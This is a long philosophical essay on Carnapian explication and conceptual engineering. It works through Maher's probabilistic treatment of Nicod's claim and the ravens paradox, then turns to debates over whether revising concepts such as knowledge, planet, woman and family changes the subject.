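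But that was because they had stopped finding it tempting. Someone who no longer believes in witches needn't ask how they fly. They can still ask why so many people believed in witches, and a believer who is starting to have doubts may need to know. People who have stopped saying that things are simply warm or cold can leave the corresponding question about the plate to historians. Luke still talks that way, and the argument still seems sound to him.

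## Maher's defence: learning about a vague concept from a precise one

Patrick Maher, of the University of Illinois, defended explication as a way to learn about a vague old concept by using a precise new one. We then go back to the old concept, so nobody has to give up a word. Maher had complained that Carnap's pocketknife analogy does not help anyone who wants to understand the pocketknife, and he meant his defence to do so.

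### From S to S′ and back

Maher considers a case where we want to know whether a sentence S of ordinary language is true. We explicate the concepts in S, use the explicata to form a corresponding sentence S′, and find out whether S′ is true. Maher grants Strawson that this doesn't yet answer our question, which was about S. But S′ can help us answer it in ways that involve ambiguity, correspondence and translation.

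1. Ambiguity. When we try to write S′, we often discover that S was ambiguous or left something out.
2. Correspondence. If the explicata have matched their explicanda in other cases, we have some reason to expect a match here too, and so to think that S is true if S′ is.
3. Translation. We can put the proof or disproof of S′ back into ordinary words and see whether it still seems sound. If it does, we have a direct argument about S.

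The juror who wondered about the smudged fingerprint could use all of these. When the statistician asks her, "More probable given what?", she may realise that she hadn't decided whether to take the accused's alibi into account. She can ask how well the statistician's function has agreed with good judgement in other cases. She can also ask the statistician to explain, without formulas, why its value went up. If the reason is that very few other people could have left such a print, she can judge for herself whether it is a good one.

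### Nicod's claim

Maher's own example is the French philosopher Jean Nicod's 1923 claim that a law of the form "All F are G" gains support from anything that is both F and G. For example, a black raven supports "All ravens are black". The word "confirm" is ambiguous, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Nicod as asking how a fact can "affect [the law's] probability", so Maher takes "confirms" to mean "raises the probability of".

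When we try to state Nicod's claim exactly, we notice that whether one thing raises the probability of another depends on what else we know, which Nicod didn't specify. Maher (2005), in *Confirmation Theory*, gives a case in which the claim is false. Suppose we already know that if there are any ravens, at least one of them isn't black. Then a black raven refutes "All ravens are black".

Maher examined the case in which we have no background evidence. Hempel, who discovered the paradox about confirmation that Carnap tried to solve, thought that Nicod's claim was true in that case. The statistician I. J. Good argued that it was false. Somebody with no evidence about anything has little reason to expect that there are ravens, since they are only one very specific kind of thing. If there are none, "All ravens are black" is true by standard logic, because there is no raven to make it false. So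 this person should think that this law is probably true. If they then see a black raven, they learn that ravens exist, and if ravens exist, they probably come in several colours. A non-black raven is therefore more likely than before, and the law is less probable.

Maher illustrates the argument with unicorns. "All unicorns are white" is almost certainly true, because there are almost certainly no unicorns. But if explorers found a white one, we would have much more reason to think there might be a brown one.

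### Two things and a raven

In *Probability Captures the Logic of Scientific Confirmation* (2004), Maher tested Nicod's claim with an exact explicatum of probability. He supposed that the law covers just two things, *a* and *b*, so that it is false only if at least one of them is a non-black raven. Before any evidence, he put the probability that a given thing is a raven at 0.001 and the probability that it is black at 0.1, which makes the probability that it is a non-black raven 0.001 × 0.9, or 0.0009.

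We also need a rule for learning about *b* from *a*. Suppose we have examined n things, and k of them had some property whose starting probability was g. Then the probability that the next thing has the property is

(k + 2g) / (n + 2)

The starting probability therefore counts for as much as two observations. A starting probability of 0.1 rises to 1.2/3, or 0.4, if the first thing we examine has the property, and falls to 0.2/3, or about 0.07, if it doesn't. Maher favoured 2 because, when the starting probability is 0.5, it makes every long-run proportion equally probable before we observe anything.

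What we apply the rule to depends on whether being a raven and being black are statistically independent, which means roughly that ravens are black as often as other things are. If they are independent, we apply the rule to "raven" and to "non-black" separately and multiply the results. If they aren't, we apply it to "non-black raven" as a single property. Maher found the two possibilities equally plausible in advance, so we give each a probability of one half and take the average. (These probabilities stay at one half after we examine the first thing.)

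Suppose that *a* turns out to be a white shoe, which is neither black nor a raven.

- If the properties are independent, the probability that *b* is a raven is 0.002/3, or 0.00067, and the probability that it is non-black is 2.8/3, or 0.933. The product is 0.00062.
- If they aren't, the probability that *b* is a non-black raven is 0.0018/3, or 0.0006.

The average is 0.0006 to four decimal places, so the shoe has lowered the probability that *b* is a non-black raven from 0.0009 to 0.0006. Suppose instead that *a* is a black raven.

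- If the properties are independent, the probability that *b* is a raven leaps to 1.002/3, or 0.334, and the probability that it is non-black falls only to 1.8/3, or 0.6. The product is 0.2004.
- If they aren't, the probability that *b* is a non-black raven is 0.0006, as before.

This time the average is 0.1005, so a black raven has raised the probability that *b* is a non-black raven from less than one in a thousand to about one in ten.

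| What we learn about *a* | Probability that *b* is a non-black raven | Probability that all ravens are black |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0009 | 0.9985 |
| It is a non-black non-raven | 0.0006 | 0.9994 |
| It is a black raven | 0.1005 | 0.8995 |

(To get 0.9985, we add 0.0009 for *a* to 0.0009 for *b*, subtract 0.0003 for the chance that both are non-black ravens, which we would otherwise count twice, and take the result from 1.)

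So the precise counterpart of Nicod's claim is false, since a black raven lowers the probability of the law from 0.9985 to 0.8995. This happens because the probability that *b* is a raven rises sharply, which is Good's argument in numerical form. When we translate the calculation back into ordinary words, we get the argument about the unicorn.

### Why the claim seemed true

Strawson wanted a philosopher to explain why a false step had seemed true. Maher's explanation is that we may confuse Nicod's claim with a different one, that if we already know something is a raven, then learning that it is black confirms that all ravens are black. The second claim needs hardly any conditions to be true.

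With Maher's settings, learning only that *a* is a raven lowers the probability that all ravens are black from 0.9985 to 0.09, because the law can now be true only if *a* is black, and most things aren't. Then learning that *a* is black raises the probability to 0.8995. Anyone who considers only the second step will see strong support for the law, but learning that *a* is a black raven involves both steps, which together leave the law less probable than it was at the start.

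Hempel's puzzle about ravens, which he published in 1945, depends on Nicod's claim. It arises because many people find all of these plausible:

- With no background evidence, something that is both F and G confirms "All F are G".
- Evidence that confirms a statement also confirms any logically equivalent statement.
- With no background evidence, something that is neither black nor a raven does not confirm "All ravens are black".

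Nicod's claim implies that a white shoe confirms "All non-black things are non-ravens", since it is a non-black thing and a non-raven. But that statement is logically equivalent to "All ravens are black", so the shoe confirms that too, and we have a contradiction.

Maher rejects Nicod's claim, which is enough to remove the contradiction, but he also denies that the shoe is irrelevant. Observing the shoe raises the probability of the law from 0.9985 to 0.9994. Maher says this shouldn't surprise us, because *a* might have been a non-black raven and we have found that it isn't, and because *b* is now less likely to be one.

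Under the same rule, learning only that *a* is not a raven raises the probability of the law to 0.99940. Then learning that *a* isn't black either lowers it to 0.99939. So the shoe's colour gives the law no support. The support comes from finding that something that could have been a non-black raven isn't a raven. When we imagine a white shoe, we usually take for granted that it is a shoe and ask what its whiteness has to do with ravens. Most people rightly feel that the answer is nothing.

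### Schroeder and Preston's dilemma

Schroeder and Preston argue that Maher's method can't work in principle. If the explicatum differs considerably from the explicandum, we may be able to prove S′, but probably only because of the difference, so the proof doesn't carry over to S. If the difference is so small that the same arguments work for both, we could have argued about S directly. They allow that thinking about S′ may help someone find a good argument about S, but say that such thoughts can stay in a notebook.

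They have a further reason to distrust correspondence. We explicate a concept because it gives us trouble, so we want the new concept to behave differently in the troublesome cases. Agreement in other cases is therefore poor evidence of agreement in these. Warmth is a good example. How warm things feel usually agrees with what the thermometer reads, and by Maher's reasoning this would be a reason to expect agreement about Jessica and Luke's plate. But the plate is puzzling because how warm it feels doesn't agree with the thermometer reading.

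I find the dilemma less convincing than this point about correspondence. The dilemma assumes that we can judge an argument about S without S′, and the history of Good's argument suggests otherwise. In *Inductive Logic and the Ravens Paradox* (1999), Maher sided with Hempel and showed that Good's conclusion didn't follow from his stated premises. The missing premise was that evidence about one thing can bear on other things we know to differ from it. Good needed a black raven to make non-black ravens more likely, and the probability functions Maher used in 1999 didn't allow that. The functions he used in 2004 did, and he changed sides.

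The calculation above depends heavily on this premise. If we were certain that being a raven and being black are not independent, we would use only the second line of each calculation, and a black raven would raise the probability of the law from 0.9985 to 0.9994, as Nicod said. If we give independence a probability above about half of one per cent, a black raven lowers the probability of the law instead.

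Good's argument sounds complete in ordinary words, but Maher found a gap by trying to prove the conclusion. We can then discuss in ordinary words whether a black raven should make us take non-black ravens more seriously, and it seems clear that it should. So the explicatum can be close enough to the explicandum for the argument to carry over and still be exact enough to show what the argument assumes.

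The same history weakens the argument from correspondence. In 1999 Maher presumably thought that the earlier functions matched our ordinary judgements well enough, but those functions gave the opposite answer about Nicod's claim.

### Ravens without background evidence

Schroeder and Preston also complain that Maher's example involves background knowledge after all. They are right about the unicorn, since our knowledge of animals is why we think unicorns are unlikely to exist. Maher even introduces the example with the words "Given what we know".

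They are less clearly right about the calculation. They say that the figures 0.001 and 0.1, if not fanciful, must come from past experience of ravens and black things, and that we have no reason to expect the same frequencies in a population of two. But Maher didn't intend the figures as frequencies. Maher chose a low starting probability because "raven" is a very specific description with a vast number of alternatives that seem equally likely to apply. We can recognise that without having observed any birds.

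The exact values are arbitrary, as Schroeder and Preston say, so the fourth decimal place means little, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. If we change only the starting probability of a raven, a black raven lowers the probability of the law whenever we start below about 0.105. If we start at 0.5, it raises the probability of the law from 0.38 to 0.65. So Nicod's claim fails for rare kinds of thing and holds for common ones, as Good's argument should lead us to expect.

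Maher's reply to the philosopher Frank Ramsey suggests a stronger objection. Ramsey argued in 1926 that if there were logical relations of probability, people would agree about them in the simplest cases, and they don't. Maher replied that we learn the ordinary concept of probability from examples in daily life, many of them complicated, so it may be less clear how to apply it in simple situations that never arise. Nobody has ever been without any background evidence, so perhaps our ordinary concept doesn't settle what a person who knew nothing at all should think about ravens.

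Schroeder and Preston make the corresponding point about personal identity. If a machine turned someone into two indistinguishable copies, we wouldn't know whether to say both were the original person. They think there is no correct answer, and that this doesn't make our concept any worse. For a question like that, S′ may have a definite answer when S has none. Good's argument is persuasive enough that I doubt Nicod's claim is such a case, but we can't use the calculation to show that it isn't.

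Their best objection to the example is that it depends on doubting that ravens exist, so it doesn't help most people who are puzzled by Hempel's paradox, who know that ravens exist. We can test this with Maher's own rule. Suppose we already know that a third thing, *c*, is a black raven. The probability that *a* and *b* obey the law is then 0.834. If *a* also turns out to be a black raven, the probability rises to 0.935, so Nicod's claim holds. (These figures allow for the second observation's effect on the probability that the properties are independent.) If *a* turns out to be a white shoe instead, the probability rises to 0.930.

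Schroeder and Preston are right that Maher's counterexample to Nicod's claim doesn't resolve the paradox as most people meet it. Hempel stipulated that there was no background evidence, and Maher follows him. But anyone who knows about ravens can escape the paradox only by accepting, as Maher also does, that the shoe gives the law some support.

### Is it still confirmation?

Schroeder and Preston argue that the example shows how explication changes the subject, because Maher has replaced the scientific concept of confirmation with a different one.

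- Scientists regard many observations as irrelevant to a hypothesis. If "confirms" means "raises the probability of", hardly any observation is irrelevant.
- Scientists confirm laws, not coincidences. If nine throws of a fair die have all been sixes, the probability that all ten will be sixes has risen from (1/6)¹⁰ to 1/6, but the tenth throw is no more likely to be a six than it ever was.
- Scientists treat confirmation as a reason to take a hypothesis more seriously. A rise from 1 in 999,999 to 1 in 999,998 is no such reason.

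Maher concedes the general point. *Confirmation Theory* has an example similar to the die, in which a fair coin lands heads on the first of a thousand tosses. This raises the probability that every toss will land heads, but nobody would say it confirms that every toss will. Maher concludes that no concept of confirmation that theorists have discussed is the same as the ordinary one, though raising the probability is probably a component of the ordinary concept.

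This doesn't weaken the argument about Nicod, who asked about probability. Maher's S is a sentence about probability in the ordinary sense, and S′ is its counterpart about an exact function. Neither depends on what scientists mean by "confirm". The example about the die also doesn't fit Maher's calculation, in which the white shoe rules out one exception and also makes *b* less likely to be a non-black raven.

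The charge has more force for the ravens paradox, because people who find it absurd that a shoe could confirm a law about ravens may well have the richer concept in mind. Schroeder's own 2009 solution belongs to the descriptive tradition. He thinks the paradox arises because we imagine the world as one big bag from which we draw objects at random. In his view, it would be better to imagine many bags, and we already know roughly what most of them contain. For example, we know that a wardrobe contains no ravens, so taking a shoe out of it teaches us nothing about ravens.

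This is a good diagnosis, and Maher need not reject it. His rule also implies that if we already know something isn't a raven, its colour gives the law no support. Schroeder's diagnosis is about people who know where ravens live, whereas Maher's calculation is about someone who knows nothing. But Schroeder reached the diagnosis by comparing two models of observation, one with a single bag and one with many, so it doesn't clearly favour describing ordinary usage over building models.

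### How well the concepts match

Maher can't assume that the explicatum matches the ordinary concept in other cases, and spends much of the 2004 chapter checking whether it does. One check concerns the assumption that we confirm a hypothesis when we verify its consequences. Galileo proved that uniformly accelerated bodies would move in certain ways, and then found that falling bodies do move in those ways. With Maher's explicatum we can prove that such findings confirm the hypothesis, as long as the hypothesis wasn't already certain or ruled out, and the findings weren't certain to occur even if it was false. These exceptions are obvious once we think of them, but easy to overlook if we don't attempt a proof.

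We can also check how the probabilities handle analogy. Suppose we know that *b* is a raven and want to know whether it is black. With the settings above, the probability that it is black starts at 0.1. It rises to about 0.70 if we learn that *a* is a black raven, but only to 0.25 if we learn that *a* is black but not a raven. These probabilities seem to be in the right order.

In one important case the match fails. Take a property that starts at one half. By Maher's rule, the probability that the first n things all have it is 1/(n + 1), which is 1/100 for 99 things and 1/1,000 for 999. For a law about an unlimited number of things it is zero, and stays at zero however many favourable cases we observe. We ordinarily suppose that many favourable cases without an exception do confirm such a law. Maher acknowledges the discrepancy and avoids it by considering only laws about a finite number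 of things. Schroeder and Preston reply that Newton's first law isn't about a finite number of bodies. (They note that other probabilistic accounts don't have this defect.)

Maher checked the explicatum against examples that seemed clear. Jonah Schupbach thought experiments would be better, and the urn experiment described earlier is an attempt at one. The experimenter picked the urn at random and did not put the balls back. Schupbach converted the participants' marks to numbers between −1 and 1, the scale the formula uses.

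Suppose urn A holds three black balls and one white, urn B holds one black and three white, and the first ball is black. The probability that it came from A is 0.75. If it had been white, the probability would have been 0.25. Schupbach's formula divides the difference between these probabilities by their sum, which gives the explanation "the balls are coming from urn A" a strength of 0.5. If a participant's mark comes to 0.6, the formula is off by 0.1.

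Schupbach also compared the marks with several rival measures of explanatory strength, using both the objective probabilities and those the participants assigned. Pinder reports that the formula came closest to the participants' judgements and that its average difference from them was nearer to zero than any rival's. The second result wouldn't be enough on its own, since large errors in opposite directions cancel out. Schupbach regards the evidence as clear but not conclusive.

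An experiment like this is better evidence of similarity than one philosopher's sense that a definition sounds right. It can show that one exact concept is closer to people's judgements than another in the kind of case tested, but not that the match extends to other kinds of explanation, such as a detective's account of a burglary, where probabilities can't be worked out by counting balls. Because it concerns averages, a formula could also do well in it and still go wrong in a few odd cases, which is where philosophical problems tend to arise. An experimenter could ask people about those cases directly, but if their answers were confident and uniform, there would probably be no puzzle.

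### What is left of Strawson's objection

Maher supports his defence by citing Strawson's remark that constructing a model for comparison "may sometimes be of great help". If so, Maher argues, explication can't be like offering a physiology textbook to someone with a troubled heart. But Strawson used the textbook comparison to criticise concepts made for science, and his concession applied to models that stay close to ordinary concepts. Schroeder and Preston add that Strawson expected such models to help through their differences from our concepts, while Maher needs them to match.

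Pinder argues that we need both the precise concept and the ordinary one to argue from S′ to S. If we had given up the ordinary concept of probability, we would have no S to return to. Maher's method is therefore a use of partial explication, and Strawson's first argument doesn't apply to it. A referee suggested that theorists might replace a concept and then restore it temporarily for the argument. Pinder answers that they can, but that they are using both concepts again while they make the argument.

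Pinder thinks that Maher's method refutes the claim that a close model must remain ancillary. The argument about the old concept depends on what we derive about the new one, and we can't derive anything about the new concept until somebody has introduced it. So the explication is an essential part of the argument.

S′ is most clearly needed when we argue from correspondence. If our only reason to believe S is that S′ is true and the two usually agree, we can't remove S′ without losing the argument. But correspondence is also the least reliable of Maher's ways of getting back to S. If we translate the proof instead, somebody who had never seen the calculation should be able to accept the translated argument. Strawson could then say that the ordinary words solved the problem and the formula only helped us to find them. Good's argument shows that this help can be considerable. It had been in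 print in ordinary words for thirty years, and Maher needed the mathematics to find out what it left unsaid.

Strawson was still right that someone has to explain how the constructed concept relates to the ordinary one, as Maher's treatment of "grue" shows. Nelson Goodman invented the word for things that are either green and observed before a certain time, or blue and not observed before then. Philosophers usually say that grue things, unlike green things, give us no reason to expect others of the same kind. Maher found this claim ambiguous. Learning that one thing is grue makes it more probable that another is if we know nothing about when either is observed, but not if we know that only the first was observed before that time.

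That clarification depends on letting the basic symbols of the system stand for "observed before the time" and "green". If the second symbol instead stands for "grue" (strictly, a simplified version of it), the same theorems hold, but now a green thing observed before the time gives us no reason to expect that a thing not observed by then is green. Maher says that we get acceptable results only if the basic symbols express ordinary, simple concepts. The proofs are valid either way, so we have to rely on our understanding of "green" to know which interpretation to use.

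## What must stay the same for the question to stay the same

Maher could get back from an exact function to Nicod's claim because Nicod had stated his question, which was how a fact can affect the probability of a law. People often can't say so clearly what their philosophical problem is about. Strawson assumed that a typical philosophical problem is about our concepts. Pinder points out that a single argument can lead people to ask different questions, so a new concept may change the subject for one person but be what another was looking for.

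### Three questions about knowing

Take the argument that I might be dreaming and so don't know I'm sitting in my armchair. According to Pinder, someone troubled by it may be asking about any of these:

- The concept of knowledge, as Strawson would have assumed. We want to find out why the argument seems sound.
- Knowledge itself. The word "know" picks out something in the world, perhaps a kind of mental state, and the argument shows that we don't yet understand what it is.
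- The range of states that people can be in with respect to the facts, such as believing, believing with good reason, and knowing. We want a good way to sort them, and the argument shows that it is hard to draw the lines.

The table gives Pinder's verdicts on three concepts that could replace "know", assuming we then stop using the old concept when we discuss the argument.

| What replaces "know" | Question about the concept | Question about knowledge itself | Question about the range of states |
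|---|---|---|---|
| Contextualist knowledge (the standard shifts with the conversation) | Could be essential to the answer | Changes the subject or contributes little | Could be essential to the answer |
| Reliabilist knowledge (a reliable process produced the belief) | Changes the subject | Changes the subject or contributes little | Could be essential to the answer |
| Tacit knowledge (information stored in part of the mind, true or not) | Changes the subject | Changes the subject or contributes little | Could be essential to the answer |

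Pinder thinks that adding one of these concepts while keeping "know" doesn't change the subject, whichever question we are asking, and that the new concept could turn out to be essential to the answer.

Suppose we want to understand the concept of knowledge, and we keep "know" and add the reliabilist concept. We might argue that most beliefs from reliable processes are ones we call knowledge, that my belief about the armchair comes from such a process, and that it is therefore probably knowledge. But this wouldn't explain why the argument about dreaming had seemed sound, which Strawson also wanted to know. With tacit knowledge, even drawing the analogy is hard, because the visual system can store false information and nobody calls that knowledge.

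People who ask about knowledge itself often accept semantic externalism, a view that Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam made popular in the 1970s. On this view, what a word refers to depends not only on what its users believe about it but also on what they have been in contact with. People who talked about water in 1700 were talking about H₂O, although nobody knew that yet. Chemists who later said "H₂O" were using a new concept to talk about the same subject.

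Pinder thinks that we could replace "know" in this way only if we had good evidence that the new concept referred to the same thing. Getting that evidence might well require a grasp of knowledge that didn't depend on the new concept, and then the replacement would have contributed little. This seems to underrate the new concept. Chemists had to be able to recognise water before they could show that it was H₂O, but a child can do that, and most of the explanation of what water is came from the new concept.

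Some candidates in the table are more promising than others. "Know" can't refer to tacit knowledge, since nobody can know what is false. The contextualist concept applies to different states in different conversations, so it is hard to see what single thing it could pick out. The reliabilist concept has better prospects. Hilary Kornblith argues that knowledge is a natural kind, like gold. In *Explicationist Epistemology and the Explanatory Role of Knowledge*, Olsson (2022) argues that we can keep the insights of this theory while treating it as an explication.

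Most of us would deny that someone with a losing lottery ticket knows, before hearing the result, that it has lost. On a simple reliabilist concept of knowledge, the ticket-holder does know. If we are asking about our concept, the case shows that the reliabilist concept doesn't match it. But if we are asking about knowledge itself, a reliabilist can say that we are mistaken about it, as people who take iron pyrites for gold are mistaken about gold. A chemist can show those people that pyrites contains no gold. It is much less clear what a reliabilist could show someone who denies that the ticket-holder knows.

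Someone who wants to sort out the range of states can be more relaxed about replacing "know". She might begin with belief, justified belief and knowledge, look at how people form their beliefs, revise them and act on them, and end up with a list that leaves out knowledge and includes tacit knowledge. For her, the argument about dreaming is a technical difficulty, which suggests that any state we can be in only when we are right will be hard to mark off. Pinder thinks she would change the subject only if she replaced "knowledge" with something that isn't a state of this kind at all, such as truth. (There are truths that nobody has ever thought of.)

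Pinder accepts that one epistemologist can pursue all three projects, although the epistemologist will probably need a different replacement for "know" in each. She would change the subject if she gave the answer to one question as the answer to another. That is easy to do, because people ask all three questions with the same words, "What is knowledge?"

### Planets

Astronomers wanted a classification when they voted to redefine "planet" in 2006, and they could still ask all their earlier questions after adopting one. Belleri (2021), in *Downplaying the change of subject objection to conceptual engineering*, describes what led to the vote. In 1992 astronomers began to find that Pluto was one of many similar bodies in the Kuiper Belt, beyond Neptune. In 2005 a team announced the discovery of Eris, which is more massive than Pluto. If Pluto was a planet, there was no physical reason to exclude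 Eris, dozens of other large round bodies in the belt, or Ceres, which orbits between Mars and Jupiter. Belleri quotes the astronomer Steven Soter, who wrote that "planet" would "lose any taxonomic utility" if they were all included.

Belleri and Pinder describe the old concept of a planet differently. According to Pinder, it had no accepted definition and Eris was a borderline case, so astronomers had no existing answer to "Is Eris a planet?" to change. According to Belleri, the concept was definite enough to include Pluto, and astronomers would have had to call the newly discovered bodies planets too. On this view, the answer was yes, and astronomers deliberately changed it. Either way, we can still ask about Pluto's mass, orbit and moons without using the word "planet", and anyone who prefers the old concept can still use it to count planets.

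Pinder also uses the planet example to criticise Carnap's idea of fruitfulness. Carnap looked for laws or theorems, but astronomers value the new concept of a planet because it gives them an orderly classification. Pinder suggests calling a concept fruitful if it helps with whatever theorists introduced it for. On this view, we don't need to distinguish fruitfulness-first from similarity-first explication, because if we want to illuminate an old concept and this requires a close match, only a close match will be fruitful.

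This proposal is sensible, but it makes the verdict depend entirely on the aim. The astronomers' case was easy because they were both asking the question and choosing the new concept. Other people who ask the question may not share their aim.

### Jackson's warning and Haslanger's definitions

Conceptual engineering is the attempt to assess and improve our concepts, or the words that express them, and explication is one form of it. Carnap wanted better concepts for science, but many conceptual engineers want them for moral or political purposes and hope that everyone will adopt them. McPherson and Plunkett (2024) explain that Strawson's worry about Carnap generalises to any attempt to give an existing word a new meaning. Herman Cappelen calls this general worry "Strawson's Challenge" in *Fixing Language* (2018).

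Österblom thinks the name is misleading, and credits Koch's *Why Conceptual Engineers Should Not Worry About Topics* (2021) with showing that there are two challenges. On this account, Strawson thought that revising a concept was always irrelevant to philosophy, because philosophers should describe the concepts we have, much as grammarians describe the rules that speakers already follow. Cappelen allows revision and asks how much is too much. The two challenges do differ, but Strawson was less strict than this account suggests, since he accepted that comparing a constructed concept with our own could help.

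Frank Jackson, an Australian philosopher, had stated the general worry in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998). He compared philosophers to bounty hunters, who are looking for a person but have to study the wanted poster to know whom to look for. Similarly, we have to know what people mean by "free action" to find out whether any actions are free. Jackson imagined announcing that, whatever others might mean by "free action", he meant one that the agent would not have done if he had chosen otherwise. He could then easily prove that some actions are free even if determinism is true (even if earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens). But he would have replaced an interesting debate with a simple deduction from his own definition.

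Jackson thought we could reasonably discuss something suitably close to our ordinary conception of a free action, so he too left us to decide how close it must be.

The American philosopher Sally Haslanger's definitions of gender and race seem to go well past that point. In *Gender and Race* (2000), she defined both in terms of social position, because she wanted concepts useful to feminists and antiracists. Roughly, a woman is someone who is socially subordinate because others take her, from bodily features they observe or imagine, to have a female's role in reproduction. A man is someone whom others privilege on the corresponding grounds. Races are groups whose members are privileged or subordinate because others take their features as evidence that their ancestors came from a particular region.

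It follows that if nobody were subordinate on these grounds, there would be no women, though there would still be female human beings. Haslanger accepted this and thought feminists should try to bring it about.

Jackson's warning applies to these definitions. Suppose a sociologist asks whether women in Norway are still subordinate to men. On Haslanger's definition, any women in Norway are subordinate, because otherwise they wouldn't be women. But the sociologist was asking whether people who are women in the ordinary sense are subordinate, and would have to use other words to ask this and then gather evidence to answer it.

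Haslanger wondered how we could answer questions in everyday words "without owing obedience to the everyday concepts", and admitted that it isn't clear when a project "simply changes the subject". But she also distinguished several questions, much as Pinder does with knowledge. We may be asking what our ordinary concept of gender is, what the word actually picks out, or what concept would best serve our purposes. She offers her definitions as an answer to the last question, so the sociologist can complain of a change of subject, but a feminist who asked that question can't.

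Most replies to the charge are attempts to find something that stays the same when a word's meaning changes, so that even the sociologist's question might remain the same question.

### The same reference

Haslanger turned to semantic externalism. In "What Are We Talking About?" (2005), she considered the disputes about whether race and gender are biological, social or nothing at all, and asked whether the people on different sides "are really talking about different things". She argued that they need not be. If a word can refer to something whose nature its users misunderstand, then "woman" may have referred to a social position all along, even though most people who use it think they are talking about biology. Her definition would then be a discovery about women, like the discovery that water is H₂O, and would not change the subject.

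This only works if the word did refer to a social position. In most societies, the people in the position Haslanger described have mostly been adult human females, and vice versa, so it is hard to tell from the word's history which of the two it referred to. We have to look at cases in which someone belongs to one group but not the other. For example, people don't hesitate to call a powerful queen a woman, even if nobody has ever been in a position to subordinate her. An externalist can reply that these people are mistaken, but would need evidence of the kind Pinder asked for in the case of knowledge.

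A second difficulty is that if the reference hasn't changed, Haslanger has described a concept and not revised it, so the reply doesn't protect the revisions that most interest conceptual engineers. It doesn't fit the new definition of "planet" either. If the word had referred to the same bodies before and after 2006, astronomers would have been wrong to call Pluto a planet from 1930 until then. They adopted the new definition by vote, which is an implausible way to discover such an error.

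Derek Ball and Sarah Sawyer each argue that something important stays fixed when we appear to revise a concept. *Topics, disputes and 'going meta'*, published in *Inquiry*, defends the simpler view that conceptual engineers change concepts, and appeals to our ability to discuss our words as well as the things they stand for. Suppose two astronomers in 2005 agreed about everything from Pluto's mass to its neighbours, but still argued about whether it was a planet. We can explain this as an argument about how to use the word, without also supposing that they both had one thing, being a planet, in mind.

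A concept can change while its subject stays the same. Mamin (2025), in *Sameness of Subject Matter in Conceptual Amelioration*, starts from the view that concepts are ways of thinking, so that changing a concept always means replacing it, and examines how the subject matter can nevertheless stay the same. For example, the morning star and the evening star are both Venus, so an astronomer who replaces one way of thinking of it with the other is still thinking about the same planet. We know from observation that there is only one planet in this case, but people disagree about whether the old and new concepts of "woman" or "free will" pick out the same thing.

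### The same function

A different reply is that a concept stays the same as long as it does the same job. Haslanger defends this too, and according to Belleri her example is the concept of a family. In recent decades many people have come to see some groups as families that their grandparents would not have, such as two men with an adopted daughter. In Haslanger's view the concept has evolved without being replaced, because we still use it to keep track of how people organise domestic life, including sex, bringing up children, sharing money, and handing on property and traditions.

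Michael Prinzing's *The Revisionist's Rubric* (2018) offers conceptual engineers a general way to dismiss the charge of changing the subject, by showing that the original concept persists through the changes they propose. For Prinzing, a concept persists if it keeps its function, which is roughly what people designed it for, deliberately or not. A conceptual engineer can then change which things the concept covers without replacing it.

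Strawson could accept much of this, because he too cared about the purposes a concept serves. By the functional test, replacing "warm" with "temperature" changes the subject, as he thought, as long as reporting how a plate feels is one of the functions of "warm". The test allows only revisions that he had less reason to object to.

Belleri objects that we can describe a concept's function broadly or narrowly. Suppose someone asked in 1952 whether two men bringing up a child could be a family. If the function of the concept of family was to keep track of domestic life, we can say yes today and be answering the same question. But at the time, Western law and custom organised domestic life around marriage between a man and a woman. If the function was to keep track of domestic life organised in that way, we are answering a different question. Belleri thinks the evidence doesn't settle which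 description is right, and that many people with opposing religious and political views are arguing about precisely whether marriage is essential to a family.

Prinzing's own treatment of marriage has the same problem. People use the concept to keep track of a legal status, a religious sacrament, and an exclusive romantic relationship, and some of these uses conflict. Prinzing concludes that people who keep disagreeing about what the concept is for probably have different concepts. If so, the functional reply doesn't show that supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage were discussing the same thing, which is the case where we most wanted to show this.

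Valtonen (2026), in *Conceptual Engineering*, proposes that we identify a concept by its origin instead of its meaning or function. In the twelfth century "meat" applied to food in general, and it now applies only to flesh. On Valtonen's view we have had one concept throughout, because it has one origin. Conceptual engineers can therefore choose whether to revise a concept or introduce a new one.

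This makes it easy to keep the same concept but does little to keep the question the same. Suppose a twelfth-century traveller asks whether there is any meat in the house, meaning food of any kind, and someone who uses the word in our sense sees shelves full of bread and cheese and says no. By Valtonen's test they have the same concept, but the traveller has been given the wrong answer. People who ask a question usually care about what the words meant when they asked it.

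Functions may be more useful for deciding whether to adopt a concept than for deciding whether it is still the same one. Queloz (2022), in *Function-Based Conceptual Engineering and the Authority Problem*, argues that conceptual engineers have to show people why they should accept a new concept, and that outside theoretical work they can't just say it is more precise or consistent but have to consider what it does for the people who use it. A feminist might persuade the sociologist to adopt Haslanger's concept because it helps to explain how subordination works, and the sociologist might still keep another word for the people whose position she set out to investigate.

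### The same topic

Cappelen thinks we should look for continuity in topics, which he takes to be broader than concepts. His argument in *Fixing Language* starts from how we report what people say. Suppose Anna says "Serena is strong", comparing her with other tennis players, and Ben uses the same words to compare her with celebrities in general. "Strong" has a different extension in each remark, since someone can be strong for a celebrity but weak for a tennis player. Yet we can truly say that Anna and Ben both said that Serena is strong. Cappelen infers that they were talking about the same topic, and that a topic can survive a change in a word's meaning.

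This fits the way we talk about planets. If one astronomer said in 1990 that Pluto was a planet and another says today that it isn't, we naturally say that they disagree about whether Pluto is a planet. Belleri imagines a philosopher, Erika, who first uses "free will" to mean the ability to do otherwise and later uses it to mean being the sole source of one's actions. We can also say that Erika is still discussing free will after the change.

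But our willingness to report two people as saying the same thing depends on how precise we need to be. Belleri imagines a journalist investigating whether a prisoner was tortured. She reads reports from the United Nations, which defines torture as inflicting severe physical or mental suffering to obtain information or to punish, and from the US Department of Justice, which requires pain that rises to the level of death, organ failure, or permanent loss of a significant bodily function. The prisoner suffered organ failure, so both organisations report that he was tortured, and in one sense they say the same thing. The journalist may still want to tell her readers that they don't, because if his organs had not failed, the United Nations would have said that he was tortured and the Department of Justice would have denied it.

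Cappelen accepts that people can dispute whether two remarks share a topic. Belleri replies that they can do so in nearly every case, so the idea of a topic helps little in any particular one. Belleri seems right about the cases that matter. For example, it would not help the prisoner's lawyer to hear that both organisations were addressing the topic of torture.

Koch goes further and argues that philosophers should do without topics when they explain how far a revision can go. We can decide whether a revision is justified by discussing its merits directly. Whether the revised concept is still the same concept is a question about concepts, so it doesn't require topics either. The journalist could follow this advice. She has to decide which definition her readers ought to care about and tell them which one each organisation used, and neither task requires her to decide whether there was one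 topic or two.

### Changing the question openly

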